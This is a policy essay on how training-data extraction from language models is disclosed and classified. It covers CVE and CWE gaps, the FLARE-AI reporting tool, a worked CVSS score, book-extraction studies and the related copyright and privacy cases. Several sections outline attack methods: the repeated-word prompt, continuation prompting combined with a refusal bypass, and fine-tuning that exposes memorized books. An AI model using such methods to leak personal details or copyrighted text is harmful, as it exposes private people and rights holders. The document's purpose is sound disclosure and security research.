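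A second-hand account of the group's early thinking is a little more encouraging for people who report extraction. According to Keller's *No CVE, no problem*, a blog post from the security company Zafran, the group thought that a prompt injection flaw should generally not receive an identifier if it only lets an attacker get past a filter, but could receive one if it exposes personal data. The same reasoning ought to cover a memorized phone number, since that is personal data. However, prompt injection usually exposes data that belongs to the application's users, and the group may not have had training data in mind.

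Records of attacks on models are scarce. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. The system classed about 1.05% (roughly 1,340 records) as ordinary flaws in software that supports AI, and about 0.52% (roughly 670) as involving attacks on AI itself. The smaller figure is sensitive to small errors, because wrongly labelling one record in 200 as an attack would have produced about 640 false cases. Maugeri also matched the attacks against a 2025 list of attack types from NIST, the US standards agency, and found that some types had too few records.

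### Why memorization has no weakness type

A CVE record must give the type or cause of the vulnerability, preferably with a number from the CWE catalogue. Even a willing numbering authority would have trouble filling in this part. As of version 4.20, from 30 April 2026, CWE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* lists 17 weaknesses. Thirteen are general software mistakes that also turn up in AI products, and four are specific to AI.

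| CWE entry | What goes wrong | Does it fit memorized text? |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | A recognition system mislabels an input that somebody has altered to fool it | No |
| CWE-1426 | A product does not properly check what a generative model writes | Partly |
| CWE-1427 | A model cannot tell the developer's instructions from outside text | No |
| CWE-1434 | Somebody has set up a model in a way that produces too many errors | No |

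CWE-1426 comes closest, because it covers replies that break a product's privacy policy. A missing output filter would be an instance of it. But this weakness concerns what the application failed to catch and leaves out what the model had memorized, so it fits NVIDIA's view better than that of Nasr and colleagues. The example in CWE's entry, a ChatGPT interface that did not clean up the model's replies and so let a reply run code in somebody's web browser, is even less similar. GCVE's copy of the entry, *CWE 1426*, marks its use for real vulnerabilities as "Discouraged" because CWE may still revise the entry.

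The catalogue's maintainers acknowledge the gap in a research note on the AI list, where they explain that it remains difficult to separate common attacks on AI from the weaknesses that make them possible. Training data extraction is an attack, so an entry would have to name the underlying weakness instead, with something like "model reproduces sensitive training text". Such an entry seems to fit CWE's reasoning, because the note defines most weaknesses by insecure behaviour, whether that behaviour comes from code, design, settings or data.

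Version 5.0 may have narrowed the gap. CWE's *News & Events* (2026) reports that this version, released on 28 October, added 16 weaknesses. It also lets an entry name the phase of AI development in which a weakness arises or a remedy applies. That would be useful for memorization, because a developer can remove duplicates only before training but adds a filter afterwards.

*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) calls for a more drastic change, a separate global database of AI vulnerabilities. It argues that CVE, CWE and the NVD suit fixed flaws in code and cannot account for flaws that come from a model's behaviour or its training data. That criticism is fair of CWE 4.20, but the current CVE rules are more flexible than the paper suggests. Security teams that work from CVE identifiers might also overlook a separate database.

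### Reports that do not depend on the word "vulnerability"

Another approach sets aside the dispute over which flaws qualify. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) propose a process for machine learning models based on coordinated vulnerability disclosure. They want to keep what the security field has learned in 30 years, but argue that its practices offer no precedent for judging the impact of a flaw in a model.

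The change is mostly in the definition. A CVE vulnerability lets someone violate a security policy, while a flaw lets someone violate a policy about safety, security or any other undesirable effect of using the system. Someone who extracted a phone number from a chatbot would not have to prove that the number was confidential, a point on which several vendors' bounty rules cause trouble. It would be enough that the vendor did not intend the chatbot to give out people's phone numbers.

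Longpre and others took up the idea in a 2025 paper on flaws that outsiders find. They proposed a standard report, legal protection for testers, and shared routing so that one report could reach several vendors. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues turned part of the proposal into a working reporting tool in *FLARE-AI* (2026), which has Ghosh as one of its lead authors. The team consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

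The team first surveyed 12 existing reporting systems. Three allowed anonymous reports, and nine allowed public disclosure. OpenAI's security form had seven fields, while the form for MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI had 53. The team found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models probably have the same flaw. Many AI researchers did not know that these reporting channels existed. Researchers who had found a flaw in several companies' models repeatedly asked the team where to report it, and the team often told them to fill in several different forms.

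FLARE-AI asks for six pieces of information and accepts up to 30. It begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve sexual abuse material of children? (Possessing such material can be illegal even as evidence, so the tool directs the person to the proper authorities and does not take the report.)

Someone reporting the repeated-word attack would probably have answered no, yes and no. The first answer matters because some reporting systems accept only incidents, meaning events that have already done harm. The EU's AI Act also requires incident reports for some systems, but a leak that researchers catch early might never become an incident.

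The reporter can then download the report or have the tool send it to chosen developers, government agencies and databases. Software can read the report, so once the reporter names a model, the tool can suggest its developer as a recipient. The tool doesn't store reports by default. In August 2023, Nasr's team had no comparable way to reach the companies that built products on the affected models.

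Wide distribution has drawbacks for this kind of flaw. An embargo becomes harder to keep as more organisations know about the flaw. A report on extraction may also contain leaked personal details, such as a phone number, and sending it to a dozen inboxes would spread them further. FLARE-AI screens for illegal images but not for personal details. Reporters could mask these details, as the GPT-2 researchers did in their paper, and give the originals only to the vendor.

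Longpre and colleagues also acknowledge that a shared channel for unfixed flaws would attract attackers, that small developers may struggle to connect their systems to it, and that people will disagree about what counts as undesirable behaviour. NVIDIA's complaint about noise applies more strongly to this channel than to CVE identifiers, because a channel open to every flaw will receive many trivial reports. To deal with this, the tool is designed to collect enough detail for recipients to sort reports quickly. This approach is plausible, but the team has not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

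A flaw report form does not protect the person who files it from legal action. Longpre and colleagues call legal protection for good-faith testing essential and acknowledge that their tool leaves difficult questions of liability open. A team that repeated the 2023 study today would still depend on each vendor's promise not to sue.

By June 2026, FLARE-AI was a public demonstration. Several organisations involved in its design, including security coordinators, incident databases and AI developers, had committed to connecting to its routing system. Most proposals of this kind do not get that far, but the commitment does not oblige the organisations to act on the reports they receive.

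### The 2023 attack as a public record

A record of the repeated-word attack would not have been hard to write. The one below is an illustration that uses the published findings.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Affected model | gpt-3.5-turbo, through OpenAI's programming interface; the ChatGPT website also diverged in reporters' tests |
| Dates | Behaviour first noticed 11 July 2023; training data recognised 31 July; reported to OpenAI 30 August; published 28 November |
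| How to reproduce | Ask the model to repeat a one-token word forever, followed by 50 copies of the word |
| Evidence | Runs of 50 or more tokens that exactly match public web text; more than 10,000 distinct passages for $200 |
| Rate | About 3% of output, against 0.02% with snippets of Wikipedia |
| Harm | Personal details confirmed in 16.9% of 15,000 outputs; no known misuse |
| Weakness type | No suitable entry in CWE 4.20 |
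| Remedy | Filter on prompts that repeat a single token, in use by 4 January 2024; extended to Dropbox's two-token string by 29 January |
| Status | Published prompt blocked; researchers later extracted memorized text by fine-tuning |

The first field needs more than a product name. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, and how and where the user accessed it, yet most forms have a field only for the model. OpenAI ran several versions of gpt-3.5-turbo during 2023, so the dates in the record help identify the version, as a version number would for ordinary software.

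The rate is easy to misread. In *Extracting GPT's Training Data*, a post on his security blog, Schneier (2023) repeated the researchers' higher figure, which came from their most effective configuration. A useful record would state the word, the number of queries and the unit of measurement along with the percentage. Otherwise a vendor might test a less effective word and conclude that the report was exaggerated.

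A record of the flaw needs separate fields for remedy and status, because the remedy did not remove the flaw. Under the CVE rules, a numbering authority should update a record when important information changes. News articles are a poor substitute because nobody has to keep them up to date. SecurityWeek reported that the attack no longer worked, while CPO Magazine said it was unclear whether OpenAI had fully dealt with the problem.

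### A CVSS score for the attack

A security team would also expect a severity score. The attack appears to have no official score, so the calculation here is only an illustration. It uses CVSS version 3.1, which scores a flaw by how easy it is to exploit and how much damage it does.

Each answer about ease has a fixed value. An attacker can work over the network (0.85), needs no special conditions (0.77), needs an ordinary account (0.62) and does not need another user to do anything (0.85). The formula multiplies these values together with a constant:

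exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 2.84.

The damage depends on the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, written C, I and A:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)].

The attack altered no data and did not take the service down, so I and A are 0 and the impact is 6.42 × C. This version of the formula applies when the damage stays within the component that has the flaw. The score is the sum of exploitability and impact, rounded up to one decimal place, but a flaw with no impact scores 0.

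| Loss of confidentiality | C | Impact | Impact plus exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Not used | 0.0 |
| Low | 0.22 | 1.41 | 4.25 | 4.3 |
| High | 0.56 | 3.60 | 6.43 | 6.5 |

Each row is defensible. CVSS counts only the loss of restricted information. The text confirmed by Nasr and colleagues came almost entirely from public web pages, so someone who regards everything on the web as unrestricted would have to choose "None". An attack that printed private people's phone numbers would then get the same score as no flaw at all.

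"Low" applies when an attacker obtains some restricted information but cannot control which information, or when the loss is limited. It fits this attack because someone who typed "poem" could not ask for a particular person's address and might get a software licence instead.

"High" normally means that everything in the affected component has leaked. It also applies when only some information leaks but the consequences are direct and serious, as with an administrator's password. An old address could be that serious for somebody hiding from a violent former partner. CVSS scores assume the reasonable worst case, and such a case is plausible when thousands of passages can be extracted for $200. The score doesn't account for the number of people affected, so a leak of one address and a leak of 10,000 can get the same score.

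For the 2023 prompt alone, "Low" seems the better choice, because the attacker completely lacked control. Both 4.3 and 6.5 count as medium severity, so the label depends more on the answer about special conditions. The attack often failed, and an assessor who took that to mean it was difficult would replace 0.77 with 0.44. That would lower the scores to 3.1 and 5.3, and 3.1 is below medium. But repeating a failed attempt cost almost nothing, so it is hard to call the attack difficult.

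Fine-tuning changes the assessment again because it sometimes let an attacker supply the beginning of a chosen document and get the continuation. A "Low" rating applies when the attacker lacks that kind of control. An assessor might therefore have raised the score for the memorized text after OpenAI blocked the original prompt.

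## 2025 to 2026: books extracted from four vendors' models, and the legal stakes

CVSS scores do not reflect who owns leaked text, which mattered in 2025 when researchers at Stanford and Yale extracted long passages of novels from models made by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In one case they recovered nearly all of the first Harry Potter book. They treated this as a security flaw and gave the vendors 90 days' notice. Before the 90 days ended, a German court ruled that song lyrics memorized in a model's weights were infringing copies.

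### An opening sentence, then requests to continue

*Extracting books from production language models* tested each model by giving it part of a book's opening, typically from the first sentence or two, and asking it to continue the text word for word. The researchers went on only if the reply contained at least 60% of the rest of that opening in one unbroken run. If 20 words were missing, for example, the model had to produce 12 of them in a row.

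They then repeatedly asked the model to continue until it refused or wrote a phrase such as "THE END", or until they reached a fixed limit on requests. They supplied none of the book's text after the opening. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused it, so the team had to use a known method of getting past refusals.

The team tried 13 books, 11 of them still under copyright in the United States. Most were already known to be heavily memorized by Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, so the results are weak evidence about more obscure titles. As a check, the researchers also tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the training data for all four models had been collected. None of the models could continue its opening, as one would expect if the successes with older books came from memory rather than skilful guessing.

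### Counting only long passages

A model reciting a novel makes small slips, such as a missing word or a changed name. An exact comparison would break the recitation into many fragments, while a very forgiving one would count phrases that any novelist might write. The researchers used a score called near-verbatim recall:

recall = m / |B|.

Here |B| is the number of words in the book, and m is the number of words the model reproduced in long, nearly exact passages.

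To find m, a program lists the runs of identical words that appear in the same order in both texts. It joins runs separated by no more than two words and discards any still shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and discards any shorter than 100 words. The gaps must be about the same length in both texts, and the program never counts the words inside them.

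Suppose a book has 1,000 words and the model's text matches it in five places.

| Matching run | Gap before it | After the first round | After the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 words | None | Joined to the next run, making 115 | Part of a 145-word passage |
| 45 words | 1 word | Part of the 115 | Part of a 145-word passage |
| 30 words | 6 words | Kept | Part of a 145-word passage |
| 12 words | 200 words | Discarded | |
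| 80 words | 150 words | Kept | Discarded |

The recall is 145/1,000, or 14.5%. Counting every matching word would have given 23.7%. The score leaves out the 80-word run, which the model had almost certainly memorized, since it is about twice as long as the 50-token minimum that Nasr and colleagues used. The score can also miss passages that the model reproduces in the wrong order, so it is a cautious lower limit.

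### From a whole novel to one chapter

The table gives the best run for each model on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost covers the requests to continue.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Requests to continue | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |
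| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |

The longest string from the 2023 attack on ChatGPT was only a little over 4,000 characters long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced almost all of *1984* and of two books in the public domain, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. But most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, and the method failed on one novel, *The Duchess War*, with all four models.

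The researchers do not rank the models, and the figures would not support a ranking, because the team tuned the settings separately for each model and mostly reported the run that recovered the most. GPT-4.1 scored only 4.0% because it refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, after reproducing about 3,200 words. It sometimes refused a request and later complied with an identical one. The team recovered more text when it started again from the first sentence of each chapter and retried after refusals, so GPT-4.1 had memorized more than the 4.0% recovered in that run.

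The results matter more as evidence of what the weights contain and how well the vendors' safeguards work than as a way to get cheap books. Extracting a novel from Claude would not save money. The Gemini run cost less than most paperbacks, but about a quarter of the book was missing or too garbled to count.

### What the vendors did in 90 days

On 9 September 2025, the team told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI about the results and its plan to publish. The study lists all of them except xAI as having acknowledged the report. By 29 November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in the Claude interface. Nobody has established why, and vendors regularly withdraw older models for commercial reasons. The procedure still worked on some of the systems when the 90-day disclosure period ended on 9 December, and the team published the study in January 2026.

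The 2023 embargo on the repeated-word attack had given OpenAI time to deal with one strange prompt. This time, the main prompt was a request to continue a piece of text, which novelists and students send to chatbots every day. A vendor could hardly block such requests, so it would have to recognise the book in the reply instead. Google already had a filter that did this, and it sometimes made Gemini return an empty reply with a note about reciting copyrighted material, but the team still recovered three quarters of the Harry Potter book.

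Waiting longer might not have helped, since there was no sign that a fix was only weeks away. The researchers limited the harm by publishing full comparisons only for *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. They describe notifying the vendors but, like the 2023 team, don't mention notifying the people whose text the models had memorized, in this case the books' authors and publishers.

### A document from Claude's own training

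A few days before those 90 days ended, news spread of a very different extraction. The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character* describes how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long text about the model's character and ethics, which he posted on the forum LessWrong.

Weiss had asked about the system prompt, the instructions a vendor places before each conversation. Models often invent parts of it, but Claude kept including a section called "soul_overview", which seemed oddly specific. According to the account quoted by Willison (2025), Weiss generated the reply ten times, and the only difference was one missing parenthesis. He concluded that Anthropic had trained the model on the text, and that it was not in the system prompt.

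Outsiders can use this test to recognize memorized text when they have nothing to compare it with. It would have been little use on output from the repeated-word attack, which seldom produced the same string twice. It is also not conclusive, since a model can repeat the same invented text ten times. Willison had seen the post but held off writing about it until Anthropic confirmed the find.

Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, wrote on X that the text "is based on a real document" and that the company had trained Claude on it, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Confirms ‘Soul Document’ Used to Train Claude 4.5 Opus Character* (2025). Her wording leaves open how exact the extracted copy was. She added that Anthropic intended to release the full version, which it did in January 2026. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts its length at more than 35,000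 tokens.

An embargo would have protected almost nobody in this case. The text was Anthropic's own guidance for its model. It contained no personal information such as phone numbers, and the company already planned to publish it. The need for 90 days of secrecy evidently depends on whose text the model has memorized.

### A dispute about fine-tuned models

In March 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that fine-tuning could make GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduce up to 85% to 90% of some copyrighted books. They trained the models further on novels, then prompted them with plot summaries of passages from other books. Some outputs matched the originals for more than 460 consecutive words.

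Cooper, who co-wrote the Harry Potter study, argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) that the headline figure is unsound. The figure counts any run of five matching words, pooled from 100 attempts at each passage, so a phrase like "two cups on the table" could match by coincidence. The summaries also gave the models names, events and sometimes wording from the book, so a capable model might rebuild a short phrase without having memorized it.

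Cooper wanted the researchers to repeat the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained, because any "memorization" the procedure found in those books would have to be false. Liu's team had instead run a comparison with GPT-4o fine-tuned on machine-written stories. That model still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, which Cooper said the paper had described as near zero.

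Cooper also complained that the paper did not report how long the matches were. A version that does report this supports much of the criticism. In tests on authors whose books were not used for fine-tuning, the models covered 48.5% of a book on average. About three quarters of that coverage came from runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% from runs of 50 words or more. By the stricter 50-word standard, the average falls below 3% of a book. The same version adds two checks for chance matches against unrelated books. These should catch stock phrases but do not seem able to catch wording that a summary supplied.

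One exception was *Coraline*: GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of it in runs of at least 50 words, which neither chance nor a summary could plausibly explain. Cooper accepts that the longest passages are genuine and thinks fine-tuning probably can expose a great deal of memorized text. The disagreement is about how much of a typical book these experiments recovered, and it also affects the team's results on Llama 3.1 405B, which mostly rest on the same five-word measure.

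The two sides also handled disclosure differently. Liu and colleagues call their publication "responsible disclosure", but their ethics statement mentions no private warning to the vendors. Cooper privately sent Liu and colleagues some criticisms before the paper came out, and went public six months later, after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about citing the paper in copyright suits. A vendor's engineers can check an overstated leak in a bug report within days, but an overstated figure in a lawsuit may influence a judge who has no such means of checking it.

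### A "rare bug" in the New York Times case

OpenAI had been defending such a suit from The New York Times since December 2023. In a January blog post, OpenAI (2024) called regurgitation a "rare bug" and described memorization as a failure of the learning process, much as a software company might describe any defect. But the newspaper's lead lawyer, Ian Crosby, answered that the post "concedes that OpenAI used The Times's work", according to KTVZ's *OpenAI claims copyright lawsuit from The New York Times is ‘without merit’*.

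OpenAI also complained that the Times had mentioned seeing its articles in ChatGPT's output but repeatedly refused to share examples, even though OpenAI had promised to investigate and fix the problem. Withholding evidence from the vendor would defeat the purpose of coordinated disclosure, but it makes sense for a newspaper preparing to sue. If OpenAI had blocked the prompts, the Times could no longer have shown a court the copying as it happened.

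The same post described deliberately manipulating a model into regurgitating text as a breach of OpenAI's terms of use. The following month, OpenAI told the court that the Times had paid someone to hack ChatGPT to get "highly anomalous" outputs, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says New York Times Used Prompt Hacking for Articles* (2024). Nasr and colleagues had also manipulated ChatGPT into regurgitating text, though they had warned the company privately and were not seeking damages. But the post mentions no exception for research, so a cautious researcher might wonder whether OpenAI would treat their testing as research or as hacking.

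By October 2026 the argument had turned to how often copying happens in ordinary use. OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one in 830,000. The 3% that Nasr and colleagues measured doesn't conflict with this, because they got it by asking the chatbot to repeat "poem" forever, which very few users do.

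Which figure matters depends on the question. Sag (2026), a law professor, argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that courts should judge a model by its outputs "under realistic conditions". That is sensible if the issue is whether people read ChatGPT instead of buying a newspaper. Security teams start from the reasonable worst case, which is equally sensible because a single leak can harm the person whose address it reveals. A vendor could therefore be right to tell a court that memorization is rare and still have a serious flaw to fix.

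The case also depends partly on the difference between model-level and application-level flaws. OpenAI says the publishers confuse what its models learned in training with ChatGPT's browsing feature, which fetches current news from the web. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the Wikimedia Foundation made a similar distinction in a brief supporting neither side. The foundation thought that training the models was probably fair use, the American exception that permits some copying without a licence, but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. On that view, OpenAI's greater legal exposure comes from the application, which it could change without retraining its models. As of 2 November 2026, the judge had not ruled, and the US government was among those backing OpenAI on fair use.

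Evidence of extraction could matter more in future American cases than it has so far. In 2025, judges in suits against Anthropic and Meta found that training a language model could be fair use, within limits. As the Harry Potter study notes, both judges said the plaintiffs had not shown that the models reproduced substantial parts of their books.

Liu and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, argue that weak safeguards could change the outcome. When authors sued Google for scanning their books, Google's measures to keep the full texts secure reassured the court. The court also acknowledged that poorly protected copies could weigh against fair use, because leaked copies might replace sales. If courts apply this reasoning to language models, a report showing that a vendor's safeguards can be bypassed is also evidence against the vendor's legal defence. Cooper replies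 that extracting text is not the same as replacing a book in the market. Scattered fragments that cost hundreds of dollars to extract, and that make sense only to someone who already has the book, are a poor substitute for it.

### Lyrics in the weights

A German court has gone further and treated a model's weights as able to contain copies. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple requests. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court largely ruled in GEMA's favour.

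The judges had to decide whether the models contained the lyrics. According to PwC's *LG München*, they compared the lyrics in the training data with ChatGPT's replies and ruled out coincidence because the texts were too long and complex. The 50-token rule rests on essentially the same reasoning, but the court could treat the lyrics as part of the training data without having to infer that they were.

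The court concluded from this that memorized lyrics are a reproduction under copyright law, even before anyone asks for them. European law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. De Bandt's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* explains that, on the court's reading, this exception may cover training only if the model does not memorize protected works. The court also held OpenAI, not the users who typed the requests, responsible for the replies. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) notes that the court dismissed a separate claim that ChatGPT had attributed altered lyrics to the wrong people.

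According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. A filter on ChatGPT's replies could meet the first demand but not the second, because the lyrics would still be in the weights. The order therefore raises the question of whether a company that blocks an exploit without removing the vulnerability can lawfully keep its model on a German server.

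OpenAI's appeal to the Higher Regional Court in Munich was still pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). By then the Munich Regional Court had reached a similar conclusion about Suno, an American company whose model generates songs. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that on 31 July 2026 the court ordered Suno to stop storing six musical works as parameters in its model and stop offering that model in Germany.

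According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the judges compared the model to JPEG images and MP3 recordings, which also store a work as numbers and lose some detail. The comparison works well for a song that a model can reproduce on request, but less well for most of the training data. Anyone with the right program can open the picture in a JPEG file, whereas a model holds traces of billions of texts, and nobody has shown that the great majority of them can be recovered.

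A few days before the first Munich ruling, a British judge had taken the opposite view of an image generator. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court found that the model was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures used to train it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge might have decided differently if the evidence had shown copies in the weights. If they are right, extraction results could expose a developer to claims in every country where it distributes a model, even if it trained the model entirely in a country that permits such training.

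### When a model contains personal data

Privacy regulators have had to answer a similar question about phone numbers and addresses. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, issued an opinion that AI models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, even though they consist only of numbers. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood both of someone extracting personal data about people in the training set and of queries producing such data, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators decide case by case and should consider every method that someone is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

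Gpt-3.5-turbo would have had trouble passing that test in 2023, when a cheap attack made it leak people's contact details. A model's legal status could also change suddenly even if its weights stay the same, because an outsider may report a cheap new attack on a model that had seemed anonymous.

One such method applies to diffusion language models, which can fill gaps anywhere in a text instead of writing only from left to right. A company or public agency might train a model on sensitive records and then publish them with the names blacked out, perhaps to comply with a transparency rule. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) shows that someone could sometimes recover the names by asking the model to fill in the blanks.

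*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) treats a model's leak of somebody's details as a disclosure of personal data, which counts as "processing" under European law and needs a legal basis. Deciding who is responsible is harder, because a security researcher, a criminal collecting addresses and an ordinary user might all trigger the same leak, and the consequences depend on each person's role and intentions. Good intentions help a researcher but do not exempt them from the law. A team in Europe that collected thousands of leaked phone numbers to prove a flaw would need its own justification for keeping them.

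### The cost of admitting memorization

A vendor that calls memorization a bug can admit to it with little risk, because users expect software companies to fix bugs and the company decides how. If memorized text is an infringing copy, the same admission may help a plaintiff. The most useful thing a vendor can tell an outsider is that a leaked passage was in its training data, but that is also what its lawyers would least want it to confirm in writing.

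There is too little evidence to show that lawsuits have silenced vendors. OpenAI confirmed Dropbox's extraction findings in early 2024, weeks after the Times sued. Three of the four vendors acknowledged the Harry Potter study while facing actual or possible copyright suits, but acknowledging a report does not confirm its contents.

Vendors seem more forthcoming when nobody else has a claim to the text. Anthropic publicly confirmed the document that Weiss had extracted, which it had written itself. OpenAI has also volunteered evidence of memorization when the issue was the fairness of a test. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI retracted SWE-Bench Verified, which measures whether models can repair real software faults, after finding that leading models could reproduce the reference solutions almost word for word. The lawsuits concern the same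 property, which is usually called contamination when it affects a benchmark, but OpenAI could admit it here without giving up a legal defence.

The legal stakes affect researchers too. Coordinated disclosure aims to get a flaw fixed, but a plaintiff benefits if it stays open long enough to demonstrate in court. Cooper, who until December 2025 worked for Microsoft, OpenAI's co-defendant in the Times case, says a growing share of memorization research comes from people with a personal stake in the litigation. Partly for this reason, Cooper has decided not to start new work in the area. Vendors have some reason to treat an extraction report as the first step towards a lawsuit, and researchers have some reason to expect this.

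European privacy law may give vendors a better reason to look for leaks themselves. Under the Data Protection Board's opinion, a developer that wants regulators to treat its model as anonymous should be able to show them documentation, including how well the model resisted known extraction attacks, so a company that never tested its model would have little to show. Copyright law gives vendors less reason to test, at least in Munich, where an internal test that found memorized lyrics would also have found the infringement.
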